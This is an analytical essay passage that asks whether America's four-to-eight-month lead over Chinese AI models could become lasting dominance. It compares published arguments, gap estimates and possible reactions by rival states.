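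Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion better than from economic decline. A state could keep its deterrent and still lose most of its influence over trade, technology and weaker countries. Nuclear deterrence therefore limits the military argument for dominance more than Davidson's economic one.

Rivals would also have time to react, at least in the slower scenarios. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader has five times its income. The strongest package of measures restricted the leader's chips, slowed its research and made it harder to expand its hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the package prevented it in 93 per cent when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent when it was. Acting earlier helped, but a poorer follower may not have enough control over supply chains to impose such restrictions.

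RAND's model omits military reactions, and Davidson sets them aside too. Kokotajlo's scenario requires that nobody attack the leading country or cut off its trade. This condition is demanding because a government that believed it had six months before permanent defeat would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader's data centres. Iran has already attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Alliances could help followers pool their resources, or give the leader the majority of world output that it lacks alone.

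### How far Chinese models are behind

Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from a test that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did much worse at finding ways to break into computer systems, which matters more for military power than coding websites does. That result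 is fairly uncertain because CAISI based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

Other analysts measure the gap in test scores. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These figures come from different tests and do not convert into months. On a test the best models have nearly mastered, a 3 per cent difference could represent a long delay.

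Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model that scored just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers the curves because comparing individual models overstates or understates the gap.

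The gap may also be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed attributed this to American export controls, China's still immature chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one.

A lead of four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the broader tests. The table compares it with what each argument needs.

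| Argument | Lead needed | What else must happen | Is four to eight months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, main case | One to three years | Military research becomes about ten times as fast | No |
| Aschenbrenner, fast case | Months | AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | About six months | Progress becomes about 100 times as fast, in industry too | Roughly |
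| Davidson | More than half of world output | The leader stops its technology from spreading | A lead in models alone is not enough |
| Sytsma | A head start of 3 to 24 months | The gaps feed on themselves for a decade or more | Yes |

The current American lead is thus long enough to become dominance only under arguments that assume AI progress is self-reinforcing or close to it. The comparison covers only released models, so a much better unreleased model in an American or Chinese laboratory would change it. It also leaves out hardware, where the American advantage may be larger, and deployment in factories, where China may be ahead.

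The same gap in months can also matter more if the leader's progress speeds up. If the United States automated AI research first and began to progress ten times as fast, China could still be seven months behind, but those months would contain almost six years of progress at the old pace.
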